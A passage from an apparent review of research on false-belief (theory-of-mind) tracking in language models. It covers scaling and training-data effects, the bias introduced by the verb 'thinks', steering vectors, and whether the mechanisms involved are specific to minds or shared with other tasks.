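| 7 billion | 30% | 84% | 57% | 30% | 16% |
| 13 billion | 74% | 54% | 64% | 74% | 46% |
| 32 billion | 91% | 55% | 73% | 91% | 45% |

The last two columns show that larger models respond more to what the character knows, even though their true-belief accuracy falls. The smallest model favoured the starting place almost equally often whether or not the character had seen the move. The difference grew to 15 percentage points at 7 billion parameters, 28 at 13 billion and 46 at 32 billion. For people, an overall accuracy of 82.7% implies a difference of about 65 points, assuming that equal numbers read each kind of passage.

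Larger OLMo 2 models responded more to what the character saw, but the two largest also had a stronger general preference for the starting place. That preference depended heavily on whether the last sentence contained the word "thinks".

The exact scores are less certain than the trend. The 13-billion-parameter base model averages 64% in this table but scored 74.5% in the study by Trott and colleagues, where it also beat the 32-billion-parameter version. The two teams calculated the probability of a word differently, and they may have tested slightly different versions of the base models.

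### Grammar long before beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared when OLMo 2 learned grammar with when it began to pass belief tests. They measured grammar with BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a correct sentence, such as "The dogs bark", a higher probability than the nearly identical but incorrect "The dogs barks". BLiMP covers 67 grammatical patterns.

OLMo 2 passed 80% on grammar after 0.05% of its training tokens but needed 12.5% to score above chance on belief tracking. That is 250 times as much text, although the paper describes the difference as 25 times. Its appendix instead lists less than 25 billion tokens for grammar and at least 300 billion for stable above-chance performance on belief tracking, a factor of about 12. Grammar came well before belief tracking in each comparison, but the size of the gap is unclear.

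The thresholds also understate the gap, since 80% is a much higher bar than any score above chance. The 7-billion-parameter model used for the detailed comparison scored only 57% on the belief passages at the end of pretraining. Its belief scores rose and fell from one checkpoint to the next, while its grammar scores stayed high.

This order fits the earlier calculation, in which grammar reduced the training loss far more than belief tracking did. But the results don't show that this difference caused belief tracking to appear later, because belief passages are also longer and take more steps to work out.

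### Size and training text together

Trott and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of training tokens, but they compared finished models from different families, which also differ in their data and design. Checkpoints let researchers follow one network as it trains on more text.

Rivière and colleagues tested checkpoints from four Pythia models and three OLMo 2 models. They found that extra parameters helped only when the model had been trained on a large amount of text. All the Pythia models, including the one with 12 billion parameters, stayed at chance. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 also stayed at chance, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, towards the end of the main stage of pretraining.

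Pythia may have failed because its training stopped too early. It trained on 300 billion tokens, about as many as the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 needed before it stayed above chance, according to the appendix by Kouwenhoven and colleagues. But the two model families also trained on different text, which may also have contributed to Pythia's failure. Training a Pythia model on several trillion tokens of its original kind of data would help separate these explanations.

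Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 abruptly became more accurate on false-belief passages whose last sentence described only an action, and at the same time less accurate on true-belief passages that contained "thinks". We would expect both changes from a stronger general preference for the starting place, so the improvement alone isn't good evidence that the model had suddenly learned to track beliefs.

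The change may also have been more gradual than it looks. Rivière and colleagues spaced their checkpoints further apart later in training, so hundreds of billions of tokens could separate two neighbouring points on their graph.

Nobody has shown what changed inside the network at that stage. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* identifies attention heads involved in answering belief questions in two tuned models, but does not establish whether they form during pretraining or become sharper afterwards. Researchers could look for similar heads in successive OLMo 2 checkpoints.

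### Facts about the story before beliefs

If belief tracking depends on following a story's events, a model should learn to report those events first. Rivière and colleagues tested this by adding new final sentences to the same passages. They also asked about the belief of the character who moved the object and always knows where it is. The table shows their sentences, adapted to the story about David's wine, and the results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

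| Sentence to complete | Right answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the story, David put the wine in the … | garage | Accuracy rose earlier and generally higher than on belief passages |
| At the end of the story, the wine was in the … | fridge | Accuracy rose earlier and generally higher than on belief passages |
| The person who moved the wine to the fridge was … | Marta | Accuracy rose earlier and generally higher than on belief passages |
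| The person who put the wine in the garage was … | David | The model favoured Marta throughout training |
| Marta thinks the wine is in the … | fridge | The finished base model favoured the garage |

The results for the wine's location fit the expected order. The model also correctly named Marta as the person who moved the wine, but this is weaker evidence because it named her even when the right answer was David. A model that always answered "Marta" would get one of these questions right without tracking who did what. The bias toward Marta remained when the researchers reworded the questions to make them as similar as possible.

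The error about Marta's own belief is stranger. She moved the wine herself, so whether David saw her do it should not affect where she thinks it is. Yet the model's odds of saying she would look in the garage rather than the other place were about 2.5 times as high when David missed the move as when he saw it.

The model therefore seems to have detected that the story contained a false belief without reliably tracking which character held it. GPT-3.5 had made a similar mistake about Mark in Ullman's story about the cat. Such a model can pass the standard test because the question is always about the character who was away.

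The order of learning is also limited evidence that one ability supports the other. Questions about the wine's location are easier, so a model might learn to answer them first even if it used a separate method for belief questions. Rivière and colleagues suggest that the model may have several overlapping sensitivities rather than a single ability to reason about minds.

### A boundary between 3 and 7 billion parameters

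*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses a simpler test that gives a clearer threshold. In its short texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". The researchers varied who painted first, so a model that repeated the last colour would be right only half the time.

Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed. Pythia repeated the last colour. Qwen 2.5 scored 87%, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders of the painters. Falcon 3 was unreliable in both orders. Three models with about 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2 families, passed regardless of the order.

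This doesn't mean that a model needs 7 billion parameters to track beliefs. Qwen 2.5 was the only family that failed at the smaller size and passed at the larger one. The other comparisons were between different families, and Pythia was trained on much less text than the OLMo 2 model.

The boundary depends partly on the prompt. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 again reached 87%, this time in either order. It apparently had some ability to connect what Carol saw with what she believed, but did not use it reliably without examples. The same method failed on texts that stated both a character's belief and a conflicting reality, where the examples taught the model a strategy that depended on sentence order.

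The threshold also depends on the test. OLMo 2 passed the cup test with 7 billion parameters, but the base model of that size got only 30% of the false-belief stories right. The cup test states who saw whom, whereas the stories require the model to work this out from who was in the room.

### Pythia follows objects but not beliefs

Drożdż and Heilbron found that the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model outperformed people at locating objects in the stories about tidying a room, but performed at chance on the belief passages.

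Rivière and colleagues averaged their results over all the Pythia checkpoints they tested. When the last sentence of a passage described only an action, the 12-billion-parameter model favoured the object's real location in 71% of false-belief passages and 68% of true-belief passages, compared with 54% and 58% for the 1-billion-parameter model. The larger model followed the object better, but what the character had seen made almost no difference to its answer. Very young children make a similar mistake when asked where Maxi will look for his chocolate.

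This supports the view that entity tracking is not enough for belief tracking. The order in which the places are mentioned can't explain the preference for the real location, because it is balanced across the passages. But the comparison with the tidying stories is less direct than it could be, because those stories are shorter and no one in them is absent. Testing Pythia on where the wine really is at the end of each belief passage would be a better control.

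The studies of Pythia's internal activity suggest that it contains some information about beliefs, but that information had little effect on its answers to the 192 passages.

A language model can therefore write fluent sentences and follow objects through a short story without responding reliably to what characters know. This is evidence against the claim that any reasonably good predictor of text must track beliefs. It doesn't refute the same claim about a nearly perfect predictor, since Pythia is far from one.

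### How much text a child needs

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) estimates that a 13-year-old may have heard only about 100 million words. By comparison, Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The table is based on the rough assumptions that a token equals three-quarters of a word and that children hear words at a constant rate.

| Learner | Words heard or read | Performance on false-belief tests |
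|---|---|---|
| Child aged three years and eight months | About 28 million | About half of answers correct |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | About 225 billion | At chance overall, including true-belief controls |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters, when it first beat chance | 225 to 370 billion | Slightly above chance overall, including true-belief controls |
| OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters, after the main stage of pretraining | About 3.75 trillion | 74% on false beliefs, 54% on true ones |

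By this estimate, OLMo 2 needed roughly 8,000 to 13,000 times as many words to beat chance as a child has heard by the age when children answer correctly half the time. The scores come from different tests, but no plausible adjustment would remove a gap that large.

The gap could be even larger. *BabyReasoningBench* (2026), a set of reasoning tests for models trained on child-sized amounts of text, cites an experiment in which 15-month-old infants seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs. At the same rate, those infants would have heard about 10 million words. Psychologists disagree about whether such experiments measure an understanding of belief.

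Children also see where people look, take part in conversations and find out when they have misunderstood someone. The comparison therefore shows that these models learn about beliefs inefficiently from text alone, but it doesn't explain why children learn so much faster. Trott and colleagues suggest testing possible explanations, such as social interaction or innate abilities, by building each into a model's training or design.

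### Removing social text from the training data

The most direct way to find out which text matters would be to remove it and retrain the model. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on belief tracking by December 2026. Kouwenhoven and colleagues call for pretraining without standard false-belief stories, to test whether OLMo 2 had learned a familiar pattern from those stories.

Researchers could remove different kinds of text to test different explanations:

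| Text removed | What a large drop in belief scores would suggest |
|---|---|
| Sally–Anne stories and discussions of them | The model had relied on a familiar test pattern |
| Sentences such as "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the cupboard" | This grammatical form helps models learn about beliefs, as the de Villiers propose for children |
| Fiction and conversations | The model learns about beliefs from a broad range of social situations |

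Each experiment would need a comparison model trained on data with the same amount of text removed at random. Otherwise, a drop in performance could result from having less training data. The researchers would also have to test grammar and entity tracking, because removing most fiction could make a model worse at following any story.

It would be difficult to filter examples of belief tracking out of the training data. A program can find the names Sally and Anne or the word "thinks", but it would easily miss a court report about a driver who hadn't seen a road sign. If a model trained on the filtered text could still track beliefs, it might have learned to do so from examples the filter missed.

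Cost is another obstacle. Small models usually fail these tests already, so removing text from their training would reveal little. Based on the evidence from OLMo 2, a useful experiment would require at least two models with 7 billion parameters or more, each trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers could spend less by starting from a published checkpoint, but that model would already have been trained on some of the text they wanted to remove.

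## How the word "thinks" changes the answers

Half of the 192 passages end by naming a belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") and half by describing an action ("David goes to get the wine from the"). A reader who has followed the story should give the same answer to both, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that language models often don't. Across their 17 models, "thinks" raised accuracy when David's belief was false and lowered it when it was true, a pattern the researchers call a crossover.

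The table shows how the word "thinks" changes OLMo 2's answers at the last checkpoint of pretraining, before any tuning. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers on 48 passages.

| David's belief and the last sentence | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, "thinks" | 29.2% | 56.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
| False, action | 25.0% | 4.2% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
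| True, "thinks" | 75.0% | 68.8% | 18.8% | 35.4% |
| True, action | 77.1% | 100% | 89.6% | 75.0% |

The wording made almost no difference to the smallest model. With the 13-billion-parameter model, using "thinks" raised the score on false-belief questions from 26 to 45 out of 48 but lowered the score on true-belief questions from 43 to 9.

A model can show this pattern without tracking beliefs. Rivière and colleagues also found it in the Pythia models, which performed at chance overall. Averaged over its checkpoints, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia favoured the starting place in 40% of passages with "thinks", whether or not David had seen the move, compared with about 30% of those with the action wording.

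### Why false-belief scores mislead

A model that always named the old place after "thinks" would get all 48 false-belief passages right and all 48 true-belief passages wrong, or 50% overall. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 got 54 of these 96 passages right, or 56%. A researcher who tested it only on false beliefs with "thinks" would have seen it score 94% and might have concluded that it tracks beliefs almost perfectly. Kosinski's first set of stories had this weakness, and some of its test sentences began with "She believes that".

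The same model got 72% of the action passages right, and those answers depended much more on whether David saw the move. It named the garage 54% of the time when he missed the move and 10% of the time when he saw it, a difference of 44 percentage points. After "thinks", the difference was only 13 points (94% against 81%). Similarly, Trott and colleagues had found that GPT-3's log-odds responded more strongly to the character's knowledge when the last sentence described an action.

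The action sentence also favors one answer. Nobody can get wine from a garage that no longer contains any, so "goes to get the wine from the" suggests the fridge even when David is mistaken. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter model named the object's real location in 94 of its 96 action passages. The crossover measures the difference between the two sentences, not how much each contributes to it. An ending such as "David looks for the wine in the" would be a better comparison, because people can look for things in the wrong place.

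Models do badly on true-belief stories in some tests but not others. In *CogBattery* (2026), 54 models averaged 89% on true-belief stories and 77% on false-belief ones, while people scored about 98% on both.

### What "thinks" suggests about the facts

Linguists call "think" a non-factive verb. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) explains that such verbs entail neither the truth nor the falsity of what follows them. For example, "Jane thinks that Bill bought bread" leaves open whether he did, while "Jane knows that Bill bought bread" presupposes that he did, because "know" is a factive verb.

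Rouillard and Schwarz treat "believe" and "know" as the weak and strong members of a pair, where only "know" presupposes that the belief is true. A speaker who was sure that Bill bought bread could have said "knows", so "thinks" suggests that the speaker is unsure or believes that Bill bought none. This hint is called an anti-presupposition. It is weaker than an entailment, because the speaker can cancel it by adding "and she's right".

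Kouwenhoven and colleagues apply this to the test. In a true-belief passage, the narrator knows that the wine is in the fridge and that David watched Marta put it there. "David thinks the wine is in the fridge" is accurate, but "knows" would be the natural verb. A reader who assumes the narrator chose the word carefully may suspect that David is wrong, and the only other place in the story is the garage.

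Psychologists have given a similar explanation for why some children pass false-belief tests but fail the true-belief version. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks …* (Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues, 2022) notes that people normally discuss someone's view of a situation only when that person could be mistaken. Children may therefore suspect a trick when asked about a belief that is obviously true.

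### People lean the same way

GPT-3's answers had shown a bias towards the starting place after "thinks". In 2026, Trott and colleagues checked whether people had the same bias. They reanalysed people's answers from their earlier study, and fitted the same kind of statistical model to the choices of each of their 41 language models.

The participants shared the bias. The word "thinks" multiplied their odds of naming the starting place by about 2.8, an increase of 1.02 in the natural log of the odds. The increase for the median language model was 1.08, and the human figure fell at the 49th percentile of the models. But what the character had seen affected people's answers much more than it affected those of any of the 41 models.

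Trott and colleagues suggest that the effect of "thinks" is easier to learn from text because it is tied to the word itself. If writers often use "X thinks" for doubtful or false claims, a model can learn the association, provided it can also judge how likely the claim is. Working out what David knows, by contrast, may require a representation of the whole scene.

The same bias is more likely to mislead a reader who is less sure what David saw. Suppose one reader of a true-belief passage would give the garage a probability of 5% without the word "thinks", and another would give it 45%. Multiplying the odds by 2.8 raises the first figure to 13% and the second to 70%, so only the second reader changes the answer. These invented figures show how people could share the bias and still be right most of the time. Kouwenhoven and colleagues note that adults also find the true-belief passages somewhat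 harder than the false-belief ones, though the difference is far smaller than in models.

Although the median model matches people, individual models vary widely. The coefficients ranged from 1.5 in the opposite direction to 11.67 in the same direction as people's, and larger models tended to have a stronger bias. But in the OLMo 2 results above, "thinks" makes the overall odds of the starting place about 15 times as high at 13 billion parameters and only about 4 times as high at 32 billion. Some of the variation may arise because Trott and colleagues converted each model's probabilities into one definite choice per passage, which can turn a slight but consistent preference into a very large coefficient.

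### The "think" vector

Kouwenhoven and colleagues then looked for the effect inside the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they chose because its answers depended so heavily on the wording. They ran it on pairs of passages that differed only in whether the last sentence named a belief or described an action. At the last token of each passage, they recorded the model's internal activity and subtracted the action version from the "thinks" version. The result is a list of numbers, *v*, which they call the "think" vector. They added it to the activity *h* while the model processed other passages:

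h′ = h + λv

Setting λ = 1 should make the model respond as if the sentence had contained "thinks", and setting λ = −1 should do the opposite.

A vector made from the story about wine might carry information about garages and fridges. To rule this out, the researchers left one story out at a time, so that they always tested a vector on a story that had played no part in making it. They tried layers 8 to 16 and found the clearest effects in layers 10 to 12:

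| Passage | Accuracy after adding the vector | Accuracy after subtracting it |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, action | Rose | Fell |
| False belief, "thinks" | Fell | Fell |
| True belief, action | Fell | Rose |
| True belief, "thinks" | Changed little | Rose |

Most of these changes fit the crossover. Adding the vector to action passages raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, as the word "thinks" does. The exception was false-belief passages that already contained "thinks", where adding the vector lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that the model was already near its maximum there and that the redundant addition disrupted it.

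Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe the vector as the causal driver of the model's behaviour on the test. The experiment shows that changing this activity changes the answers, but what the activity represents is less clear. The two endings differ in more than one word, since one describes a belief and the other an errand. Because "thinks" already makes the model favour the starting place, the difference between the two versions may also include a general preference for whichever place came first in the events. Leaving out one story at a time wouldn't remove this preference, because the preference would apply to every story. The researchers propose testing the vector on factual questions about the same scenes. If adding the vector also made the model say that the wine really was in the garage, the vector would be changing the model's answer about the wine's actual location and not just about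 David's belief.

### A shortcut or a fair reading of the word

The crossover could come from a shortcut. Many stories in the training text resemble Sally and Anne's, so a model may have learned to associate "thinks" with the old place after somebody moves an object. Or the model may have learned something true about how people use the word, so that some of its errors on true beliefs are reasonable responses to an odd sentence. The human results favour the second explanation for why the bias exists, but they don't justify how strong it is in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which named the old place in 81% of the passages where David had watched the move.

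Research on children suggests a way to separate the explanations. In *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* (Schidelko and Rakoczy, 2025), 165 children aged four to seven watched short animated stories. Those who had passed an ordinary false-belief test answered only 20% of true-belief questions correctly in the standard version. In another version, a cat watched somebody move a flower and then went away for a while, and a cow missed the move. Because the cow was mistaken, there was a reason to ask about the cat too. Children who assumed that anyone who had been away would look in the wrong place should still have answered the question about the cat incorrectly, but the children generally answered correctly about both animals.

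The psychologist William Fabricius objected that this success could be due to the older children. Rakoczy and Schidelko (2026), in *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development*, replied that among children who had passed the ordinary test, every age group got at least 75% of this version's true-belief questions right. They acknowledge that this analysis was exploratory.

Researchers could give language models a story in which David watches Marta move the wine but Tom does not, then test "David thinks the wine is in the" and "Tom thinks the wine is in the" separately. A model that always names the old place after "thinks" would get only Tom right. If the model had failed on true beliefs because stating them seemed pointless, the contrast with Tom should help it get both right.

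The existing passages are a rough version of this test, and the result favours the shortcut. In the versions where David missed the move, his belief differs from Marta's, yet the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still got hers wrong. By Rivière and colleagues' figures, the odds of the garage were about nine times as high with "Marta thinks" as with the action wording. However, no one appears to have tested people on these passages, and the sentence about Marta comes abruptly after one about David returning home.

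Testing more verbs would also help, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared only one belief verb with one kind of action. If models have learned what the words imply, "knows" should make them more likely to answer "fridge", and "wrongly thinks" should make them more likely to answer "garage". Some languages have a single verb for "wrongly think", such as the German "wähnen", though Sander (2025) notes in *A Puzzle About Anti-Factives* that such verbs seem rarer than factive verbs such as "know". Mandarin has *yǐwéi*, and *The roles of language and executive function in Mandarin-speaking children's theory of mind development* reports that children do better on false-belief tests when the question uses it. A model that has learned what *yǐwéi* implies should favour the old location more after that verb than after a neutral Mandarin verb for "think".

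A study of a different task shows how much the choice of verb can matter. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten instruction-tuned models statements such as "I believe that X", followed by "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe", the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember", but with "seriously doubt" the models were 14 points more accurate when X was false.

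In most of these errors, the models let the facts override the user's belief, whereas OLMo 2 overlooked that David knew where the wine was. So models don't follow a general rule that belief verbs introduce false claims. Nguyen and Salim also found that telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four expressions including "believe" and "think". The models could evidently do the task but had often checked the facts instead. Telling tuned models to ignore the choice of verb might similarly show whether they can recover David's true belief.

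Researchers could check this more directly using OLMo 2's published training data. They could sample sentences of the form "X thinks that …" and count how often the surrounding text shows the claim to be false. They would have to leave out "I think", which often means "maybe", as *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning over time* notes about children's speech. They could then compare the count with one for sentences about actions. If "thinks" shifts the model's answers about as much as these counts would justify, the model has learned how writers use the word. A much larger shift, or one that appears only in stories about moved objects, would point to a shortcut.

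## Whether the machinery is specific to minds

Other things besides beliefs can differ from the facts. After Marta moves the wine, a photograph from that morning still shows it in the garage. Text is full of outdated and imaginary versions of things, so pretraining could give a model general mechanisms for keeping them apart, which would also work for beliefs. Or it could produce mechanisms that deal only with minds. Psychologists and neuroscientists have debated the same question about people for more than twenty years.

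### Outdated photographs and the human brain

Researchers usually compare false-belief stories with stories about photographs. *Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives a typical pair. In one story, Julia sees an ice-cream van drive to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall, so she will look for it at the lake. In the other, she photographs the van by a pond, and it then moves to the market place, but the picture still shows it by the pond. A reader has to remember the old location in both stories, but only the first is about a mistaken person.

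Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, scanned people's brains as they read stories. A region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet responded to stories about a character's thoughts, but not to non-social stories about false representations. The difference is reliable. In *The Neural Bases of Directed and Spontaneous Mental State Attributions*, this region on the right side of the brain was more active in all 19 participants for stories about beliefs than for those about photographs.

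Researchers disagree about what the region does. Mitchell argued that it is not selective for theory of mind, because a similar region responds when people redirect their attention in tasks with no social content. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, used higher-resolution scans and found two neighbouring regions, with peaks 6 to 10 millimetres apart. Callejas, Shulman and Corbetta (2011), in *False belief vs. false photographs*, proposed instead that the photograph stories strain working memory more, because people have less practice with outdated photographs than with mistaken people, and that activity in the region falls as that strain rises.

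Studies of brain injuries also suggest some shared machinery. *Testing the domain-specificity of belief reasoning* compared 11 patients on matched tests about false beliefs and photographs. Those with a selective impairment on false beliefs also had trouble with photographs, and those who could handle false beliefs could handle both.

The comparison is flawed because the old photograph correctly shows where the van was when Julia took it, while her belief about the van's current location is false. A brain region that responds more to the belief story might therefore be responding to the error rather than to the mind.

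Everyone agrees that false-belief tests also draw on general abilities such as memory. *The neuroscience of theory of mind* (Saxe, 2006) points out that the dispute is about whether children need machinery specific to reasoning about minds as well. The same question applies to language models.

### A slot for the colour and a router for the point of view

In July 2026, Oliver Steele, Jiangtao Wen and Yuxing Han looked for where a model separates a character's belief from the facts. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* uses simple texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

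The researchers put the two sentences in random order so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour. Each text also named two colours, so the model couldn't succeed by copying the only one available. This second precaution mattered on a harder test, about one character's belief about another's belief, where a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the text named one colour and 28% when it named two. The base models also needed a few worked examples before they could answer the question about reality, and the researchers worded the examples differently from the test sentences.

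Steele and colleagues first examined the model's activity at the colour word. They trained a program to find a small part of that activity that changed the model's answer about Anna's belief when they replaced it with the matching part from a text with another colour. Replacing this part had 89% to 95% as much effect on answers about the real cup as on answers about her belief. It should not have affected those answers about the cup if it stored "blue" specifically as something Anna believes. The result held for base models from three families, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and OLMo 2. The researchers call this part a slot because it holds a colour without marking it as belief or fact.

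In a tuned Qwen model, a probe of the activity at the colour word could still identify with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. The finding is only that the part of that activity that controls the colour doesn't depend on this information.

The choice between belief and fact happens at the end of the question. Here the researchers copied in a small part of the activity from a text about a different object and a different colour, such as a bowl that somebody believes is green:

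| Sentence to complete | What the copied activity came from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "The cup is" | Nothing copied | Usually red |
| "The cup is" | A belief that a bowl is green | Blue |
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | Nothing copied | Blue |
| "Anna thinks the cup is" | A bowl that really is green | Red |

In every successful test of this kind, the model gave the cup's own colour from the other point of view. If the copied part had carried a colour, the model would have answered "green", which it never did. Steele and colleagues call the copied part a router. The models also rely on the router when nobody interferes with them. Removing the belief router from an ordinary run of OLMo 2 cut accuracy on Anna's belief from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect.

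A model often has to infer a belief that the text doesn't state. In the test with Carol, who sees Anna paint the cup but doesn't see Ben paint it, the colour that the model infers ends up in much the same slot as a stated belief. Steele and colleagues think that a lookback, the retrieval process, puts it there. But inferring a belief takes an extra step, from what someone saw to what they believe. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the answer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in 99% of cases, while adding a sentence about who saw what never changed its answer about a stated belief. This step is a good candidate for something specific to minds, but the researchers did not find where in the network it takes place.

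### Paintings, memories and hypotheticals

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether the router handles only beliefs. They gave models texts in which the cup had one colour in reality and another in a painting, in the past, or "if things were different". They trained a router on one kind of text and used it on the others. The average score was 0.71 for Falcon 3, 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.89 for Pythia, on a scale where a random part of the activity scores 0 and a router used on its own kind of text scores 1. Beliefs were not distinct from the other kinds of text, and routers trained on paintings transferred least well.

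The sharing is limited, since in larger models the routers for what Alice "believes" had no effect on answers about what she "used to believe," and vice versa.

The three models in the main comparison have only about 3 billion parameters, and models began to pass the test with Carol somewhere between 3 and 7 billion. Pythia had the most widely shared router, yet a Pythia model of about this size repeated the last colour when asked what Carol thinks. Apparently a network can use general tools to keep a stated belief separate from reality and still be unable to work out a belief from what somebody saw.

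### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

In another study from 2026, Idil Sahin, Taylor Webb and Steven Frankland adapted the photograph comparison for language models and added a task with no people or pictures in it. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* uses three tasks with the same structure:

| Task | What changes | When the old answer is right | When the new answer is right |
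|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: where would Alice look for a taco truck? | Bob drives it from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Alice left before he moved it | Alice watched him move it |
| Photograph: where does it show the truck? | Bob drives it from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane | Someone took the picture before the move | Someone took the picture after the move |
| Python: what is in list `b`? | The program changes an item in list `a` | `b` is a copy of `a` | `b` is an alias of `a` |

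A copy in Python is a separate list, so it keeps the old item. An alias is a second name for the same list, so any change to `a` also appears in `b`.

The researchers patched each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one at a time. In some pairs of texts, they changed whether the belief, picture or list was out of date, and swapped the two places or items to keep the right answer the same. In other pairs, they changed only the answer. This revealed two largely separate groups of heads. Those in layers 29 to 35 mainly detected a mismatch between the representation and the world, while those in layers 36 to 46 fetched the answer. When both changed at once, the sum of the two sets of effects predicted the result almost perfectly (r = 0.98).

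To find out whether the tasks used the same heads, Sahin and colleagues correlated the heads' effects in each pair of tasks:

| Tasks compared | Detecting a mismatch | Fetching the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief and photograph | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Belief and Python | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Photograph and Python | 0.85 | 0.72 |

Most heads had little effect on anything, so a few strong ones could account for much of these correlations. Steering is a better test. The researchers measured how the average output of 22 mismatch-detecting heads differed between outdated and up-to-date representations. They then added this difference, or direction, to the heads' output on other texts.

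On the belief stories, the direction taken from photographs shifted the log-odds towards the other answer by 23.2 (in natural logarithms), compared with a random change of the same size. The direction taken from the belief stories themselves shifted them by 20.9, and the one from Python by 15.6. The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of the task's own direction:

| Texts the researchers steered | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from Python |
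|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100% | 111% | 75% |
| Photographs | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Python | 36% | 39% | 100% |

The heads therefore carry a signal that works across very different material, although it transfers into the belief stories better than out of them.

This signal may mean "choose the first place" rather than "out of date", because in the stories an outdated belief or picture always matches the place that the text mentions first. OLMo 2 has a similar bias towards the starting place. Sahin and colleagues could separate the two explanations only in Python, where the heads' activity closely followed whether the list was a copy or an alias, and followed the position of the answer much less closely.

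They also altered the mismatch signal just before the last group of heads. Those heads then paid more attention to the other location, but the model named that location in only 31% of true-belief stories and 5% of false-belief ones. Other parts of the network evidently help determine the answer.

Sahin and colleagues found the same two groups of heads in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but ran the steering tests only in Qwen. Both models are instruction-tuned, so Steele and colleagues' results from base models are better evidence about pretraining.

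### Signs of a specialised social system

The strongest evidence for specialisation comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which tested six tuned models on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, the physical world or social life. The study identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. Two tasks from the same area shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different areas. Disrupting the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9% on other social tasks and by 2.0% on tasks from other areas.

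These findings conflict less than they seem to. Only two of the nine social tasks concerned beliefs or goals, while the others covered topics such as emotions, relationships and norms. None of the comparison tasks was a matched story about a photograph. Han and colleagues also studied neurons, while Sahin and colleagues studied attention heads. A model could use specialised neurons to work out that someone feels proud and general-purpose attention heads to retrieve what she believes.

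Attempts to apply the brain-scanning method directly have had mixed results. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) looked for units in 11 language models that responded more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs. Switching off the top 1% lowered scores on belief tests no more than switching off random units did. Switching off units that responded to hard arithmetic lowered them more. But the researchers used only ten stories of each kind.

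*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set, with 100 new stories for each condition. Across 20 models, switching off the units it identified hurt performance on tests of theory of mind and implied meaning more than switching off the least responsive units did. However, it also hurt entity tracking by a similar amount in the models checked, so units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs can also contribute to tasks that aren't about minds.

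### Whether general tools can amount to theory of mind

Shared machinery makes it easier to see how next-token prediction could produce belief tracking. In an earlier illustration, one token in 100,000 depended on a character's false belief, so tracking beliefs would hardly lower the loss. If the same machinery also helped with photographs, memories and copied variables, and one token in 2,000 depended on it, the average reduction in loss would be 50 times as large. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a model could learn most of what it needs for tracking beliefs from text that has nothing to do with them.

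The results also weaken the claim that models have only memorised stories like Sally and Anne's. Memorised endings can't explain why a direction taken from photographs changes the answer about Alice. A more abstract shortcut could still explain it, such as "use the old value if the record came before the change". That rule would give the right answers about Alice and the photograph without any concept of belief. It would fail in Python, where the program makes both the copy and the alias before the change but only the copy keeps the old value.

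OLMo 2's errors about Marta's own belief might come from a general mismatch signal that doesn't indicate whose belief is out of date. Nobody has yet looked for such a signal in OLMo 2.

These results don't rule out machinery specific to beliefs. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation in the heads' effects on belief stories unexplained by their effects on photograph stories. The tasks also cover only simple beliefs about places and properties, not intentions, desires or beliefs about beliefs.

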